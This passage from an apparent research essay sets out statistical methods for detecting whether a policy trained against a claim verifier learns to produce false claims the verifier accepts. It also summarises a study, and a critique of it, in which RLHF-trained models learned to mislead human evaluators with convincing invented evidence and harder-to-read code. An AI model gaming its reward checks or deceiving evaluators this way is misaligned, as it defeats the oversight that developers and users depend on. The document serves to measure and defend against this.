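This mistake could hide drift completely. Suppose the base model's 10,000 claims had divided evenly between the two verdicts, and the annotators had found the same numbers of false claims in their samples, 60 and 240. The base model's false-support rate would be 20%, since 750 of its 3,750 false claims were accepted. The rate would have more than doubled during training, but the unweighted calculation would give 20% both before and after.

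Taking only one claim from each answer creates a similar problem, because a claim in an answer with 10 supported claims is four times as likely to be sampled as one in an answer with 40. If training lengthens the answers and the extra claims are less reliable, the estimate will be too low unless developers also weight each sampled claim by the number of claims in its answer with the same verdict.

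### How many claims are enough?

To detect a rise in the false share of supported claims from p₁ to p₂, each model needs a sample of about

n = [1.96·√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84·√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p̄ is the average of p₁ and p₂. The constants correspond to a 5% significance level and 80% power, which means that the test would detect a real rise of this size four times out of five. For a rise from 5% to 10%, n is about 435 supported claims per checkpoint, and the same number for the base model. A rise from 15% to 20% takes about 905, because random variation is larger when errors are more common.

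Testing several checkpoints increases the chance of a false alarm. If three checkpoints are each compared with the base model, a simple correction divides the 5% significance level by three, which raises the required sample size from 435 to about 580.

These numbers assume that the claims are independent, which is doubtful for claims from the same answer. If a model has confused two people, many of its claims about them may be wrong for the same reason. The required sample grows by a factor of

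1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of sampled claims per answer and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same answer. With five claims per answer and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.8, so 435 claims become about 780. This could still be cheaper than one claim from each of 435 answers, because annotators can reuse much of their research on the same person.

The false-support rate needs its own margin of error. In the example with 400 claims from each verdict, the 95% interval around 42% runs from about 36% to 48%, if the claims are independent. That interval is narrow enough to distinguish the rate from 20%, but not from 37%.

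### A changed mix or a changed error rate?

Once a rise is established, developers will want to know whether the policy writes more claims of a type that the verifier handles badly, or whether the verifier accepts more false claims within each type. The false-support rate can be written as

f = Σ wₖfₖ

where wₖ is the share of all false claims that belong to type k, and fₖ is the share of those that the verifier accepts. The sampling weights apply to both quantities.

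This invented breakdown matches the rise from 20% to 42%.

| Type of false claim | Base: share of false claims | Base: accepted | Later: share of false claims | Later: accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates, places and numbers | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% |
| Causes and "firsts" | 20% | 40% | 50% | 54% |
| All false claims | 100% | 20% | 100% | 42% |

Keeping the base model's acceptance rates but using the later mix gives 0.5 × 15% + 0.5 × 40% = 27.5%, so the changed mix accounts for 7.5 of the 22 percentage points. Higher acceptance within the types accounts for the other 14.5. Changing the acceptance rates first would give 7.2 and 14.8 points, so the order hardly matters here. If the two splits differ a lot, developers should report both.

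A large effect from a change in the mix of claim types points to a known weakness that developers might fix, for example by checking causal claims with a stronger verifier. A rise in the acceptance of false claims within a type is harder to interpret, since selection alone can produce one. The types may also be too broad to reveal the cause. If the policy had learned a phrasing for false dates that the verifier tends to accept, this breakdown would show only that acceptance of false dates had risen.

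Developers should choose the claim types before anyone sees the results, because if they try enough ways of dividing the claims, one will probably show an impressive effect by chance. They also need enough false claims of each type. The 800 annotated claims in the example include only 300 false ones, so dividing those into ten types would leave about 30 in each.

### Can fewer human labels do the job?

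The cheapest option is to label only the base model's claims and use the resulting error rates to correct the verifier's scores at every checkpoint. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction of this kind for language models that grade answers. In the notation used earlier for reported precision s, it gives

true precision = (s − f) / (τ − f)

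where τ is again the share of true claims that the verifier accepts. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the mix of right and wrong answers changes. But this requires the verifier's error rates to stay the same, so it assumes that there is no drift.

In the invented example, the base model has τ = 68% and f = 20%, and the later checkpoint has a reported precision of 74%. The correction gives (74 − 20)/(68 − 20), or 112.5%, although the true precision is 73%. This error is easy to notice because precision can't exceed 100%, but with less drift the result could be wrong and still believable.

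*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found this problem when comparing two models on multiple-choice exam questions. The paper measures a judge's quality as J = τ − f, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B. In the harder of the paper's two subjects, a correction that used one model's error rates for both produced a confident estimate with the wrong sign, making the better model appear worse. The two models were unrelated, not checkpoints of one run. But neither had trained against the judge, so a judge's error rates can differ widely between models even without such training.

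A safer way to save labels is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed for any dataset with a few reliable labels and many machine predictions. A stronger reference verifier checks all the claims, and people check a small random sample to correct its average. For the false share of supported claims,

estimate = average of g over the unlabelled claims + average of (h − g) over the labelled claims

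where g is 1 if the reference verifier calls a claim false, h is 1 if the annotators do, and both are otherwise 0. The training verifier can't supply g because it has already accepted all of these claims.

Suppose the reference verifier flags 10% of the 7,000 unlabelled supported claims as false. Annotators find that 60 of the 400 labelled ones, or 15%, are false. The reference verifier flags 40 of these 60 and 4 true claims, for a total of 44, or 11%. The estimated share of false claims is 10% + (15% − 11%) = 14%, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points instead of the 3.5 points from human labels alone. To get the same precision without the reference verifier, annotators would have to label about 800 claims.

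*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate remains unbiased even when the predictions are biased. A poor reference verifier can still make the estimate less precise than one based on human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by multiplying the predictions by a weight λ, chosen from the data, so that unhelpful predictions have little effect on the estimate.

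However, the labelled and unlabelled claims must come from the same distribution, as *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) states. A correction measured on the base model therefore doesn't carry over to later checkpoints. Each checkpoint needs its own human-labelled sample, although the method can reduce the number of labels required.

Errors shared by the two verifiers weaken the method further. If the policy moves towards false claims that both verifiers accept, a reference verifier used without human labels will show no drift. Mahmoud and colleagues' exploitation rate has this limitation because its reference panel consists of language models. Having people label a sample from the same checkpoint would correct the average, but the reference verifier would do little to reduce the number of human labels needed, since it would miss most of the errors that people find.

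The method fails if the human annotators make the same errors as the reference verifier. Suppose 60 of 400 claims are false, but 40 of those repeat a mistake found on many websites, and both the annotators and the verifier accept them. The annotators would report 20 false claims, or 5%, when the true rate is 15%. Collecting more labels would only narrow the margin of error around the wrong figure.

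### Do human annotators drift too?

A policy that learns to write errors that a verifier misses might also write errors that people miss. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested a version of this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward imitates human judgments. It used tasks with known answers to measure people's errors in judging the model's outputs before and after training.

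In one task, Llama-2-7B chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to read the passage and decide which answer was right. In the other task, a 7B coding model wrote programs, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to test each one. The evaluators judged outputs for 250 questions per task. They did not know which model had written each output, and they earned more money for correct decisions.

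Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model with two rewards, one from a model of human judgments on this task and the other from a model of general preferences collected on the website Chatbot Arena. The coding model's reward depended on passing the two simplest tests for each problem, which roughly imitated how the students checked programs.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted, before training | After training | Evaluators' overall error rate, before | After |
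|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The share of wrong outputs accepted is the human equivalent of a false-support rate. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on questions that both models had got wrong, so harder questions can't explain the rise. The models' real accuracy barely improved. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become careless. The evaluators' comments suggest that the trained models invented more convincing evidence and wrote programs that were harder to read.

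In *Is the Evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' Valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) examined the original paper's training code and found that it cut the passages so short that GPT-4o judged 86–88% of the questions unanswerable. The reward models never saw the passages. Training could therefore make the policy's answers more convincing but could hardly teach it to answer correctly.

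When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, a newer Llama model and the full passages, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the newer model and the shortened passages, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They found that the code also cut off about a third of the programming prompts, but they didn't retrain the other two setups or repeat the human study.

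In the forum version of the critique, Wen and colleagues reply that many developers have to shorten their training text. They also say they deliberately withheld the passages from the reward model to represent people who have no time to check a long source.

The critique casts doubt on how often ordinary training would mislead people, but it does not undermine the measurements of the evaluators. People accepted more wrong outputs from policies trained on rewards that barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. A claim verifier gives a better reward than that when it retrieves good evidence, but its reward is closer to those rewards when it finds nothing relevant and relies on plausibility. Annotators in a factuality study also have an easier job, since they judge short claims and can search for as long as they need.

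Annotator drift could hide a real change. Suppose annotators never rejected a true claim but missed false claims at the rates in the programming task, 29.6% on the base model's text and 47.9% on a later checkpoint's. If the share of supported claims that are false rose from 5% to 10%, the annotators would measure a rise from only 3.5% to 5.2%. Detecting that smaller rise would take about 2,300 supported claims per model instead of 435.

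Developers can check for this by having specialists without a time limit recheck a random sample of the annotators' labels at every checkpoint, again without seeing the verdicts or knowing the checkpoint. They can also include prompts about facts with reliable official records, such as election results or company filings, so that the estimate of the annotators' miss rate doesn't depend entirely on other people's judgment. If the miss rate is higher at a later checkpoint, the annotators' labels understate the drift, and the specialists' labels can correct the estimate just as human labels correct a reference verifier.
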